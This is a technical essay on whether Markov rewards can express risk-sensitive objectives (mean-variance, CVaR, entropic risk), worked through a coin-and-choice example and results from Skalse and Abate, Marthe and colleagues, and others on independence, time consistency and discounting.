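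The mean-variance objective with λ = 1 fails in the same way in the original coin-and-choice example. "Always take 1" returns 2 or 1 and scores 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, which beats "reverse" at 1. So if the agent would take 1 after tails, it should take 1 after heads. "Always take 0" returns 1 or 0 and scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which beats "repeat" at 0. So if the agent would take 0 after tails, it should take 0 after heads. The right action after heads depends on the plan for tails, so no reward for the heads branch can satisfy both conditions.

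### Plans that the agent later rejects

The CVaR numbers also imply that the agent changes its plan if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, it compares choosing A on heads with choosing B on heads, with a sure 3 on tails in both cases. It plans to choose B, because that gives a CVaR of 1.8 rather than 1. After the coin lands heads, only the choice between A and B remains. The agent now computes a CVaR of 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so it abandons its plan, even though the plan already accounted for heads.

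This is called time inconsistency. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), a companion paper, Gagne and Dayan say that mishandling risk can cause it too, though this cause is less familiar than hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to put too much weight on the immediate future. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) gives examples with limits on variance and on CVaR, and calls the resulting behaviour irrational.

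Before the toss, the heads branch is the worst half of the possibilities, because tails brings a sure 3 and no outcome on heads exceeds that. A plan's CVaR is therefore its mean outcome on heads, which is 1 for A and 1.8 for B. After heads, the agent looks at the worst half of that branch, which is only the worst quarter of the original possibilities, so the same formula makes it more cautious than it was before the toss.

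Gagne and Dayan distinguish three ways of using CVaR over several steps. "Fixed" CVaR applies the same level α to the future at each decision, which produces the broken plan above. "Precommitted" CVaR evaluates outcomes from the starting point, and the agent has to adjust α as it goes to stick to its plan. In the example, α rises from 1/2 to 1 after heads, so the agent becomes risk neutral and keeps B. Good luck lowers α instead. In one of their tasks, the agent has a 5% chance of dying at each step, and an α of 0.3 shrinks to 0.26 after one survival and 0.22 after two, because the bad luck the agent allowed for has not happened yet.

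Nested CVaR works backwards from the end, replacing each later decision with its CVaR and then taking the CVaR of those values. In the example, the agent chooses A after heads, and both heads and the whole tree have a value of 1. The agent never breaks a plan, but nesting has changed the objective, so the agent gives up the 1.8 that was available under the original one. Shapiro and Li report that within the coherent risk measures, a standard class that includes CVaR, only the mean and the worst case can be rebuilt by nesting measures of the same class.

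Variance causes the same problem. With λ = 3, the best policy in the coin-and-choice example is reverse, which scores 1 against 0.75 for always taking 1. But after heads, the agent chooses between a sure total of 1 and a sure total of 2. With no risk left to reduce, it takes the 2 and abandons the reverse policy.

An agent that maximises expected utility over histories never has this problem. It scores a plan by taking a weighted average of its scores for the branches, so improving any branch improves the plan, and the best plan is still best after the coin has landed.

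### Is it irrational to violate independence?

The impossibility result holds whether or not independence is a sensible requirement. But if violating independence is a mistake, a rational designer loses nothing by using a reward that cannot express CVaR.

The classic argument for independence, in Machina's version, uses a coin flip. Someone chooses between two lotteries and plays the chosen one if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they play a third lottery whichever they chose. Their choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then they face the same two lotteries as they would without the coin, so the sensible choice is the same.

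A second argument is that violating the axioms of expected utility theory costs money. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom with a "money pump", a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose the CVaR agent above holds A on heads and a sure 3 on tails. Before the toss, it will pay 0.1 to replace A with B, since that raises its score from 1 to 1.7. If the coin lands heads, it will pay another 0.1 to switch back, since that raises its score from 0.5 to 0.8. It ends with 0.8 after heads and 2.9 after tails, whereas without trading it would have had 1 and 3.

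An agent that foresees the second trade can refuse the first and lose no money. But it is then left with a plan that scores 1, even though it knows of one that scores 1.8, because it cannot trust itself to carry out the better plan.

People's actual choices are evidence for the other side. The best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, involves two choices. The first is between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. Machina reports that people most commonly take the sure $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

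No utility function allows both answers. The two choices differ only in an 89% branch that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Without that branch, each choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, gave the common answers himself and then decided that he had made an error. But Machina cites three experiments that gave people written arguments for both sides, and none found a predominant shift towards the expected utility answers.

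This evidence doesn't particularly favour CVaR, though. In the Allais pattern, people become more cautious on one branch when the other branch is better, perhaps because ending up with nothing would then hurt more. But in the reversal above, raising the tails outcome from 1 to 3 makes the CVaR agent take more risk on heads. On Allais's gambles, a CVaR agent with α = 1/2 prefers the sure million in the first choice and is indifferent in the second, because both gambles there pay nothing in the worst half of outcomes. That also violates independence, but it doesn't explain why people choose the gamble for $5 million in the second choice.

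Those who reject independence as a requirement, and not only as a description, have to answer the money pump argument. Gul and Lantto (1990) set out the argument's assumptions in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, using a theorem they credit to the economist Peter Hammond. Given mild assumptions about continuity and preferring more to less, expected utility follows from two conditions, consistency and consequentialism. Consistency means that the agent's choices in every decision tree maximise a single ordering of the final lotteries. Consequentialism means that the agent's choice at any point in a tree depends only on what can still happen from there. The CVaR agent that falls for the money pump satisfies consequentialism but violates consistency.

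Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, responds by giving up consequentialism. Gul and Lantto explain that a risk the agent ran that did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", so it can still matter to later choices. Such an agent remembers that the coin that landed heads could have brought 3 instead, so it keeps B and refuses the second trade. Precommitted CVaR behaves exactly this way. This reply seems to me to defeat the pump, but it makes the agent's choices depend on events that can no longer happen.

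Gul and Lantto replace consequentialism with weaker conditions, including one that lets an agent settle its plans for different branches separately. If "drive if it rains, cycle if it is sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it is sunny" are both optimal ways to get to work, then "drive if it rains, walk if it is sunny" must be optimal too. They prove that, for consistent agents, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, the property that a mixture of two tied lotteries ties with both. Betweenness allows indifference lines that are straight but not parallel, which is enough to accommodate many of the observed violations of expected utility. Variance and CVaR still violate betweenness because their indifference sets are not straight.

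Some tools of expected utility still work without the independence axiom. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, shows that the main results need only preferences that vary smoothly with the probabilities, because smooth preferences are approximately linear over small changes. For the mean-variance objective, the linear approximation around a policy with mean return m is the expected value of the utility G − λ(G − m)². This ranks small changes to the policy correctly, but m changes with the policy, so no single utility function works for all policies. CVaR has kinks, and the approximation fails at them.

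*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability (2018)* challenges the money pump on the grounds that an agent may care about the spread of its prospects for its own sake, and not only as a means to good outcomes, in which case its behaviour over time does not prove it irrational. How convincing this is probably depends on whose risk is at stake. For a person choosing between an apple and a banana, it is hard to see why it should matter that the coin could have given them chocolate. But a bank that has promised its regulator to limit its losses in the worst 5% of outcomes across its whole portfolio has made a commitment about all the branches together, and has a reason to keep it after learning which branch it is on.

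## Why is entropic risk a different case?

For small β, entropic risk is close to the mean-variance objective E[G] − (β/2) Var(G) (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*). For a fair gamble between 0 and 2 at β = 0.1, this approximation gives 0.95, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. But entropic risk satisfies the independence axiom, which the mean-variance objective violates, so the reason Markov rewards cannot express entropic risk must be different.

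Entropic risk orders policies exactly as E[−exp(−βG)] does. Adding 1 leaves the order unchanged and gives a more convenient utility,

u(G) = 1 − exp(−βG),

which is 0 for a return of 0 and approaches 1 as the return grows. Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent for this utility, meaning the sure return that has the same utility as the random one.

The choice that reversed under CVaR doesn't reverse under entropic risk. Option A is a sure 1, and option B returns 0 with probability 0.4 and 3 otherwise. At β = 1, the expected utilities are 0.632 for A and 0.570 for B. If a coin toss replaces the chosen option with a sure 3 half the time, they become 0.791 and 0.760. A stays ahead because the coin toss halves both utilities and adds 0.475 to each.

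### A utility that multiplies

The exponential of a sum is a product, exp(−β(x + y)) = exp(−βx) exp(−βy). If an agent first gets x and then y, its utility is therefore

u(x + y) = u(x) + exp(−βx) u(y).

The second reward adds its own utility, scaled down by a factor that depends on the first. At β = 1, a reward of 1 adds 0.632 to the utility of an agent that has nothing yet, but only 0.233 if the agent already has 1. In the coin-and-choice example, a reward that matched this utility would have to be 0.632 for taking 1 after tails and 0.233 after heads. A Markov reward with a fixed discount has to be the same in both cases.

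Suppose each reward r gives the agent a lottery ticket that wins with probability 1 − exp(−βr), and the agent wants at least one winning ticket. All the tickets lose with probability exp(−βG), so u(G) is the probability of at least one win. A second ticket matters only if the first one lost. If a designer instead gives a reward of 1 − exp(−βr) at each step, the expected total is the expected number of winning tickets, which is 0.632 for repeat, reverse and toss alike. Repeat has a lower chance of at least one win because it tends to hold two tickets or none.

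### Only affine changes of the return are possible

Skalse and Abate prove a theorem that limits what any Markov reward can do, including less obvious ones than 1 − exp(−βr). Suppose two Markov rewards on the same states and actions have the same discount γ of at least 0.5, and their returns, G₁ and G₂, put all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order, ties included. Then G₁ = bG₂ + a on every sequence, for some constant a and positive number b. This positive affine map changes nothing about risk, because the two expected returns rank all policies identically.

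A small example shows where the restriction comes from. Let γ = 0.5 and let three actions give rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1. Receiving 1/3 forever gives a return of 2/3. Alternating between 0 and 1, starting with 0, gives the same return, because 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. A second reward that orders trajectories in the same way must preserve this tie, so its middle value must lie exactly a third of the way from its lowest to its highest. Taking the square root of each reward, for example, breaks the tie because it raises the middle value to about 0.58 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

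The proof in the appendix to Skalse and Abate's paper is geometric. It represents each trajectory as a list of discounted visit counts, one per state-action pair, as the occupancy measure does for a policy. The return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. The counts are never negative and always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so each list is a point in a simplex (a triangle for three pairs, a tetrahedron for four). A trajectory that repeats one pair forever is at a corner, and one that uses only two pairs is on the edge between their corners.

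The condition that γ is at least 0.5 ensures that trajectories reach every point on the edges, because it makes every number between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) a sum of distinct powers of γ. (At γ = 0.5, this is binary notation.) A trajectory can therefore give one pair any share of the total weight by taking it at the right steps. The points in the simplex that have the same return as its centre under the first reward form a flat slice whose corners lie on edges, so some trajectory reaches each corner. These trajectories tie under the first reward, so they also tie under the second, which makes the second return constant on the whole slice. Two linear functions that are constant on the same slice differ only by a scale and a constant, and the shared ordering makes the scale positive.

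Four corollaries apply this to the usual risk-averse utilities in economics. If γ is at least 0.5 and the original reward is not trivial (meaning that it doesn't give every policy the same expected return), no Markov reward has a return that equals any of these on every trajectory:

- the exponential utility, −exp(−βG)
- a power of the return, G^(1−α), with α positive and different from 1
- the logarithm, log G
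- the quadratic utility, G − αG², over the range where it increases

The theorem applies to single trajectories, but a reward that expresses a risk measure must order policies as that measure does. The uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the two. Expected return under a new reward is an expected utility over trajectories, with the new return as the utility. For this expectation to order all lotteries over trajectories as entropic risk does, the new return must equal u(G) up to a scale and a constant, which the first corollary rules out.

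Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. At γ = 0.1, for example, one reward could give three actions the values 0, 1 and 3, and another could give them 0, 2 and 3. Under both, the first step at which two trajectories differ decides which is better, because the rewards at that step differ by at least 1 and all later steps together can shift the comparison by at most 1/3. The two rewards therefore rank all trajectories the same way, but no affine map relates their returns. This hardly matters in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

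The condition that all trajectories count is more important, since a given environment makes most sequences impossible. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. The state then reveals the whole history, so a Markov reward can equal the change in any utility at each step. In coin-and-choice, splitting the junction into one state for heads and one for tails would allow the rewards of 0.233 and 0.632. Skalse and Abate reply that designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without, and that the same reward would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. That is a good reason to care about the general theorem, but the theorem alone doesn't settle what is possible in a particular environment. The occupancy argument settles that question for coin-and-choice with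 a single junction.

The theorem does not apply to variance and CVaR because they are not utilities of the return. A single trajectory has a variance of 0 and a CVaR equal to its return, so both risk-sensitive objectives order individual trajectories as the original reward does. The arguments that they cannot be expressed as expected Markov reward use independence and occupancy instead.

### A discount that depends on the reward

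The identity u(x + y) = u(x) + exp(−βx) u(y) also suggests a way to express entropic risk. The factor exp(−βx) works like a discount on everything that follows the first reward, and it depends only on that reward. Suppose the original task has no discounting and no negative rewards. Replace each reward r(s,a) with

r′(s,a) = 1 − exp(−βr(s,a)),

and after each step multiply all later rewards by the transition-dependent discount

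γ(s,a) = exp(−βr(s,a)).

The product of the discounts before step t is exp(−βSₜ), where Sₜ is the sum of the rewards before step t, so step t contributes exp(−βSₜ) − exp(−βSₜ₊₁). Summing these contributions cancels the intermediate terms and leaves 1 − exp(−βG), the utility of the whole trajectory. The expected total under r′ is E[u(G)], which ranks all policies, including history-dependent ones, in the same order as entropic risk.

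In coin-and-choice at β = 1, heads now pays 0.632 and multiplies the next reward by 0.368, while tails pays 0 and leaves the next reward alone. Taking 1 at the junction pays 0.632. The expected totals are:

| | After heads | After tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865 | 0 | 0.432 |
| Toss | 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.316 = 0.748 | 0.316 | 0.532 |
| Reverse | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

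The junction's reward is still the same after heads as after tails. The discount carries the relevant information about the past, so the state and the reward don't have to. For the lottery tickets, γ(s,a) is the probability that a ticket loses, and the process ends at the first win.

### What negative rewards change

If r is negative, exp(−βr) is greater than 1, so the discount magnifies later rewards. It can no longer be a probability, and most definitions of a discount exclude it. The algebra still holds in a task with a limited number of steps, so the ordering is still correct. If the task always lasts exactly T steps, a designer can also avoid discounts above 1 by adding a constant c to every reward so that none is negative. This raises every return and the entropic risk by cT, so the ranking stays the same. If the length varies, adding a constant favours policies that take longer.

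The more serious problem arises in tasks with no limit on their length. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and after each step the task ends with probability 1/2. The average return is −2. But the probability of lasting n steps halves with each extra step, while exp(βn) grows by a factor of e when β = 1, so E[exp(−βG)] is infinite and entropic risk is −∞. An agent using this measure should prefer a certain return of −1,000. It should also be indifferent between this task and one that ends with probability 0.6 after each step, although the second task has a higher average return. Entropic risk at β = 1 is finite only if the probability of continuing is below 1/e, or about 0.37.

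*Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (Zhang, 2016) proves that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal even when the expected exponential of the total cost can be infinite. Mixing positive and negative rewards is harder. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) studies conditions under which the best expected utility exists and is finite, but most of its results for mixed rewards cover only stationary policies.

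### Optimising entropic risk by working backwards

The usual way to find the best policy in a known MDP is dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the task and works backwards, choosing the best action in each state given the values of the states that can follow. Howard and Matheson extended this method to entropic risk in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Without discounting, their recursion for the value of state s at step t is

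Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) − (1/β) log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−βVₜ₊₁(s′)) ],

where the value after the last step is 0. The only difference from the standard recursion is that it combines the values of the next states by entropic risk instead of averaging them.

In coin-and-choice at β = 1, the best action at the junction is to take 1, so the junction's value is 1, heads is worth 2 and tails is worth 1. The value before the toss is −log(½e⁻² + ½e⁻¹), or about 1.380, which is also the entropic risk of "always take 1" computed directly from its returns. The best action at the junction doesn't depend on the coin, because an earlier reward multiplies exp(−βG) by the same positive factor for every available action. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, by Marthe and colleagues, notes that, as a result, some optimal policy is also optimal for every later part of the task, so the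 agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

The recursion and the transition-dependent discount are two forms of the same equation. Let Wₜ(s) = 1 − exp(−βVₜ(s)). Then

Wₜ(s) = maxₐ [ 1 − exp(−βr(s,a)) + exp(−βr(s,a)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Wₜ₊₁(s′) ],

which is the standard recursion for r′ and γ(s,a). The choice of form matters for an agent that learns by trial and error. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, explain that the logarithm biases estimates from sampled transitions, whereas exponentials avoid the bias but easily become too large or too small for stable learning. On a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, direct learning of the exponentials found an optimal policy for only one of four values of the risk parameter. A version that represented them by their logarithms, with rescaled updates, succeeded for all four.

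### The only objectives that work this way

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe and colleagues examine whether a similar recursion could optimise CVaR or some other utility in undiscounted tasks of fixed length. They consider an idealised algorithm that works backwards and stores the complete return distribution for each state, rather than a single number. At each state, it keeps the action whose distribution scores best on the objective. They prove that any objective this algorithm optimises in every MDP has two properties.

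One is independence, which means that outcomes on other branches cannot reverse the ranking of two return distributions. The algorithm needs this property because it chooses between the two distributions without considering other branches. CVaR and the mean-variance objective violate independence, so the algorithm can choose wrongly when optimizing them.

The other is the translation property, which requires that adding the same constant to all returns never reverses a ranking. The algorithm chooses between future returns before it considers earlier rewards, so those rewards must not affect the choice. CVaR and the mean-variance objective satisfy this property, but many expected utilities don't. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square root of the return prefers a sure 0.3 to a fair gamble between 0 and 1, because the expected square roots are 0.548 and 0.5. If it already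 has a reward of 1, it prefers the gamble, because the values become 1.140 for the sure option and 1.207 for the gamble.

Among objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution, only the mean and the exponential utilities have both properties, if we count an increasing transformation of an objective as the same objective. The exponential family includes risk-seeking versions, which have a negative β, and the mean is its limit as β approaches 0.

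The proof begins with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which independence and continuity reduce the objective to an expected utility E[f(G)]. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of a fair gamble between 0 and h. By the translation property, adding x to both sides preserves the tie:

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)), for every x.

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x). The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every x, and only straight lines and exponentials have this property. Economists use −f″/f′ as a measure of risk aversion, so the agent must be equally cautious however much reward it has already collected. This may not describe people well, since they tend to gamble small sums more readily when they are rich.

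This method can exactly optimise only objectives for which a single number per state is enough, so storing whole distributions doesn't help with exact optimisation. The theorem implies that working backwards on the original states fails for CVaR in some MDPs, not that CVaR is impossible to optimise.

### Why discounting breaks the encoding

With a discount, the return is r₀ + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step onwards, and

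exp(−βG) = exp(−βr₀) exp(−(βγ)G′).

After one step, the agent evaluates its future with risk parameter βγ instead of β, and by step t the parameter has fallen to βγᵗ. Discounting shrinks later stakes, and an agent with exponential utility is less cautious about small stakes than large ones.

Discounting can reverse the choice of an agent that uses entropic risk. Suppose the risk parameter is β = 2, the discount factor is γ = 0.5, and the agent chooses between a sure 0.33 and a fair gamble between 0 and 1. If the payoff comes now, the gamble's certainty equivalent is −½ log((1 + e⁻²)/2), or 0.283, so the agent prefers the sure 0.33. If the payoff comes one step later, discounting halves every payoff, which makes the effective risk parameter βγ = 1. The gamble's certainty equivalent, measured at that later step, is then −log((1 + e⁻¹)/2), or 0.380, so the agent prefers the gamble.

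No Markov reward can reproduce this reversal, even with a transition-dependent discount. Suppose the task starts at the choice half the time and one step before it otherwise. (If the payoffs arrive one step after the choice, doubling them gives the same numbers.) Entropic risk ranks "take the sure payoff if early, gamble if late" above both "always take the sure payoff" and "always gamble". Under a Markov reward, each option has the same expected value from the choice onwards whether the agent arrives early or late. The mixed policy can then beat "always take the sure payoff" only if the gamble has the higher value, and "always gamble" only if the gamble has the lower value. A discount on the waiting step scales both values by the same factor, so it cannot remove this contradiction. The reversal violates the memoryless axiom used in theorems on the reward hypothesis, under which putting the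 same transition in front of two futures never changes which is preferred.

Marthe and colleagues note, in discussing their theorem, that with discounting a ranking must stay the same when all returns are multiplied by γ, as well as when a constant is added to them. Exponential utilities don't meet both conditions, which leaves only the mean.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through a longer example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5. In every other period the agent chooses between gamble f, which pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and gamble g, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. On average f pays 2 and g pays 1.4. In the first period the certainty equivalents are 0.67 for f and 1.10 for g, so the agent prefers the safer gamble, g. Two periods later, when payoffs count for a quarter as much, they are 1.52 and 1.26. The best policy is therefore to choose g once and f ever after. No stationary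 policy does this, because the agent makes every choice in the same state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit Jaquette with a proof that, with finitely many states, some optimal policy eventually stops changing. This is consistent with the agent becoming nearly risk neutral as βγᵗ shrinks towards 0. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) presents exponential utility as a way to combine attitudes to risk and time in one criterion.

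An agent that forgets how much time has passed will not carry out such a policy. In the example with the sure 0.33, it plans at the start to gamble one step later, but when that step comes, it resets β to 2 and takes the sure payoff. It abandons its plan because it restarts the calculation, not because its preferences violate independence. An agent that keeps using βγᵗ sticks to its plan.

### Adding time to the state

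Chung and Sobel solved the discounted problem in 1987 by letting the risk parameter change from step to step. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, write out the resulting recursion. If L(s; β) is the lowest achievable value of E[exp(−βG)] from state s, then, in the notation used here,

L(s; β) = minₐ exp(−βr(s,a)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) L(s′; γβ).

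The parameter on the right is γβ, so the best action depends on the state and the step number, but not on anything else about the past. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) finds that when utility is exponential and the time between decisions is random, the optimal action may also depend on the time but not on the cost so far.

Including the step number t in the state therefore repairs the encoding. For nonnegative rewards, the reward becomes 1 − exp(−βγᵗr) and the discount becomes exp(−βγᵗr). Both now depend only on the augmented state and the action, and the expected total is again E[u(G)]. The discount still has to vary between transitions. With a fixed discount, adding t doesn't help in coin-and-choice, because the agent always reaches the junction at the same step, so its reward still can't depend on the coin.

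Evan Porteus proposed a different remedy in 1975, which keeps β fixed at every step and accepts a change in the objective. As Naskar and colleagues describe it, the value of a state becomes

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) − (γ/β) log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) exp(−βV(s′)) ].

This recursion always has a stationary optimal policy, but that policy may not be the best one for entropic risk of the discounted return. In the example with gambles f and g, it chooses g forever, so the agent stays as cautious about small discounted stakes as it was about the first stakes. Naskar and colleagues report an earlier bound on the difference between the two criteria. It applies when rewards are nonnegative and every stationary policy eventually finishes the task. The optimal expected exponential over stationary policies then differs between the criteria by at most a constant times 1 − γ. The constant grows with the time the task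 takes to finish, so the approximation is best for short tasks with γ close to 1.

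## Does the result still hold if only the best policy has to match?

An agent ends up following one policy, so a designer may not care how a reward ranks the rest. The weak standard requires only that the same policies be best under both the Markov reward and the risk measure. Many tasks that fail the strong standard pass this one. For example, in the coin-and-choice task, "always take 1" is best under both the original reward and entropic risk. But the mean-variance objective and CVaR can fail even the weak standard, in equally small examples.

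### Rewards for a policy that is already known

Skalse and Abate show that the weak standard is easy to meet if the best policy is deterministic and stationary. In each state, the reward is 0 for the action this policy takes and −1 for every other action. The policy has a return of 0, and any policy that sometimes departs from it has a negative expected return. This construction works regardless of the criterion that made the policy best. Policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches still tie. Abel and colleagues count such ties as a failure of reward, but they are harmless for risk because the tied policies have the same return distribution.

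However, the designer must already know the best policy. Given the desired policies, Abel and colleagues use linear programming to quickly find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Finding the best policy can be much harder. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) describe a task that half the time ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through a series of states, each with its own whole number, and chooses whether to add or subtract that number. The variance is 0 only if the total is 0, so to eliminate variance the agent must split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every list.

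The same puzzle arises with the mean-variance objective when λ is above 2. In this task, a total of S has mean S/2 and variance S²/4, so every total except 0 scores below 0. Once the designer has found the right signs, they can make them optimal with a reward of 0 for each right sign and −1 for each wrong one, but then the agent has nothing left to work out. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals by behaviour reduces the role of computation to carrying out a given policy.

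### Ties for first place

Skalse and Abate also work out which sets of policies can be the optimal set of a Markov reward. Each state has one or more optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those. Mixing the actions of two optimal policies therefore gives another optimal policy. Their example "always go in the same direction" breaks this rule, because always going north and always going east are both acceptable, but going north in one state and east in another is not.

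A risk measure can break the rule in a single choice. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 1 and a fair gamble between 1 and 3. With λ = 1, both options score 1 under the mean-variance objective, because the gamble has mean 2 and variance 1. Tossing a coin to decide between them scores only 0.75. But any Markov reward that makes both options optimal also makes the coin toss optimal.

A designer could reasonably accept this and require only that every optimal policy under the reward also be optimal under the risk measure. A reward that favours the sure 1 meets this requirement. The failure is more serious when no Markov reward can meet even this weaker requirement.

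### When the best policy needs memory

Bowling and colleagues sketch the coin-and-choice example as a challenge to the reward hypothesis, with an unspecified large penalty on variance. With λ = 4, the scores are:

| | Mean | Variance | Mean-variance, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always take 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Toss | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
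| Repeat | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Reverse is the only best policy, and its action depends on how the coin landed. A stationary policy that takes 1 with probability p scores −0.5 − 3p + 4p², which is highest at p = 1. The best stationary policy is therefore "always take 1", which scores 0.5, half the score of reverse.

Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that ignores the past. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives this as a standard fact about single discounted objectives, and it also follows from the theorem that for every policy, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. So no Markov reward makes reverse the only optimal policy.

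In the example, reverse takes 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so under any Markov reward its expected return is halfway between those of "always take 1" and "always take 0". It can tie for best only if the reward is the same for both actions at the junction, and then repeat, the worst policy under the variance-penalised objective, also ties for best. Bowling and colleagues say no Markov reward has the same optimal policy as that objective. This is slightly too strong, because a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including reverse, but such a reward gives the agent no reason to choose reverse.

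The weak standard fails for any penalty λ above 2, not only at 4. Reverse scores 1 for every λ, and "always take 1" scores 1.5 − λ/4, so reverse scores higher when λ is above 2. Below 2, "always take 1" is best, and the original reward meets the weak standard. Randomising doesn't change this threshold, because the mean-variance objective is convex and mixing policies therefore never helps. Larger rewards lower the threshold. If the rewards are 0 and k instead of 0 and 1, it becomes 2/k, so at any λ above 0 the weak standard fails once k is large enough.

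A sceptic might blame variance itself. After heads, reverse gives up a reward of 1 only to avoid doing better than it would have done after tails. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn of this behaviour, noting that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. CVaR never favours throwing away reward, but it can require memory too. Let the coin give 2 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the junction offer a sure 1 or a fair gamble between 0 and 3. At α = 1/2, the CVaRs are:

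| | Sure 1 after tails | Gamble after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 after heads | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gamble after heads | 1 | 1 |

The best plan is to play safe when ahead and gamble when behind. It returns 3 after heads and either 0 or 3 after tails, so the worst half of its outcomes is half zeros and half threes, which gives a CVaR of 1.5. An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed has a CVaR of at most 1, even if it randomises. As with "reverse", the best plan's expected return under any Markov reward is halfway between those of "always safe" and "always gamble", so it cannot be the only optimal policy. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a similar seven-state example, in which every policy that ignores the history has a CVaR of 0.5 and a policy that uses the history does better.

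A Markov reward can match the best policies for entropic risk more often. Without discounting, the best action in a state doesn't depend on earlier rewards. If the state also includes the number of steps left, a reward of 0 for the best actions and −1 for the others makes exactly the right policies optimal, even though no Markov reward can reproduce the whole ordering in general. With discounting, matching the best policies can be impossible. In the example from Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the best plan is to choose the safer gamble g once and the riskier gamble f from then on, always from the same state. A Markov reward that makes this plan optimal must make f and g equally good, and then choosing g forever is optimal too.

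### Limits on variance

Mannor and Tsitsiklis published an example similar to the coin-and-choice one in 2011. Their agent maximises its mean return subject to a limit on the variance, instead of subtracting a penalty. It can stop immediately with 0, or toss a fair coin for a reward of 0 or 1 and then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If the variance must be 0, an agent that ignores the coin's result has to stop immediately, because no later choice can cancel the randomness. An agent that remembers the result can follow reverse and always get a total of 1.

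Memory helps here because variance depends on E[G²], which in general isn't the expected return of any Markov reward. Having two goals would not by itself make memory useful. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* reports that when each goal is an expected discounted return, a policy that ignores the past can achieve any of the best available trade-offs between them.

Randomising can also help under a variance limit. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, one action gives 0 for certain, the other gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the limit is 1/2. A deterministic agent must take the first action. An agent that takes the second action with probability p has mean p and variance 2p − p², which stays within the limit up to p ≈ 0.29. No Markov reward makes such a policy the only optimal one, for the same reason that none makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and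 scissors with equal probability, an example from Skalse and Abate.

An agent that isn't allowed to randomise can sometimes use its memory instead. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a task in which the agent passes through one of two states at random before choosing whether to take a risky action. Which state it passed through affects neither the rewards nor what can happen next. But the agent can keep the variance within the limit by taking the risky action only if it came through the rarer state.

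### Which standard should a designer use?

The main argument for the strong standard is that training seldom finds the best policy. Subramani and colleagues argue that when it doesn't, an objective is more likely to be an effective training signal if it gives the desired ordering of policies than if it only has the desired optimum. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

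A Markov reward can have the right best policy and still fail to distinguish other policies that differ in risk. In coin-and-choice with λ = 1, the original reward has the right best policy, "always take 1". Suppose one partly trained agent always takes 1 after heads but only half the time after tails, and another does the reverse. Both have a mean return of 1.25, and they tie under every Markov reward because both take 1 three quarters of the time. But the first has a mean-variance score of 0.56 and the second has 1.06, so training on a Markov reward alone doesn't favor the second, even though it has the better score.

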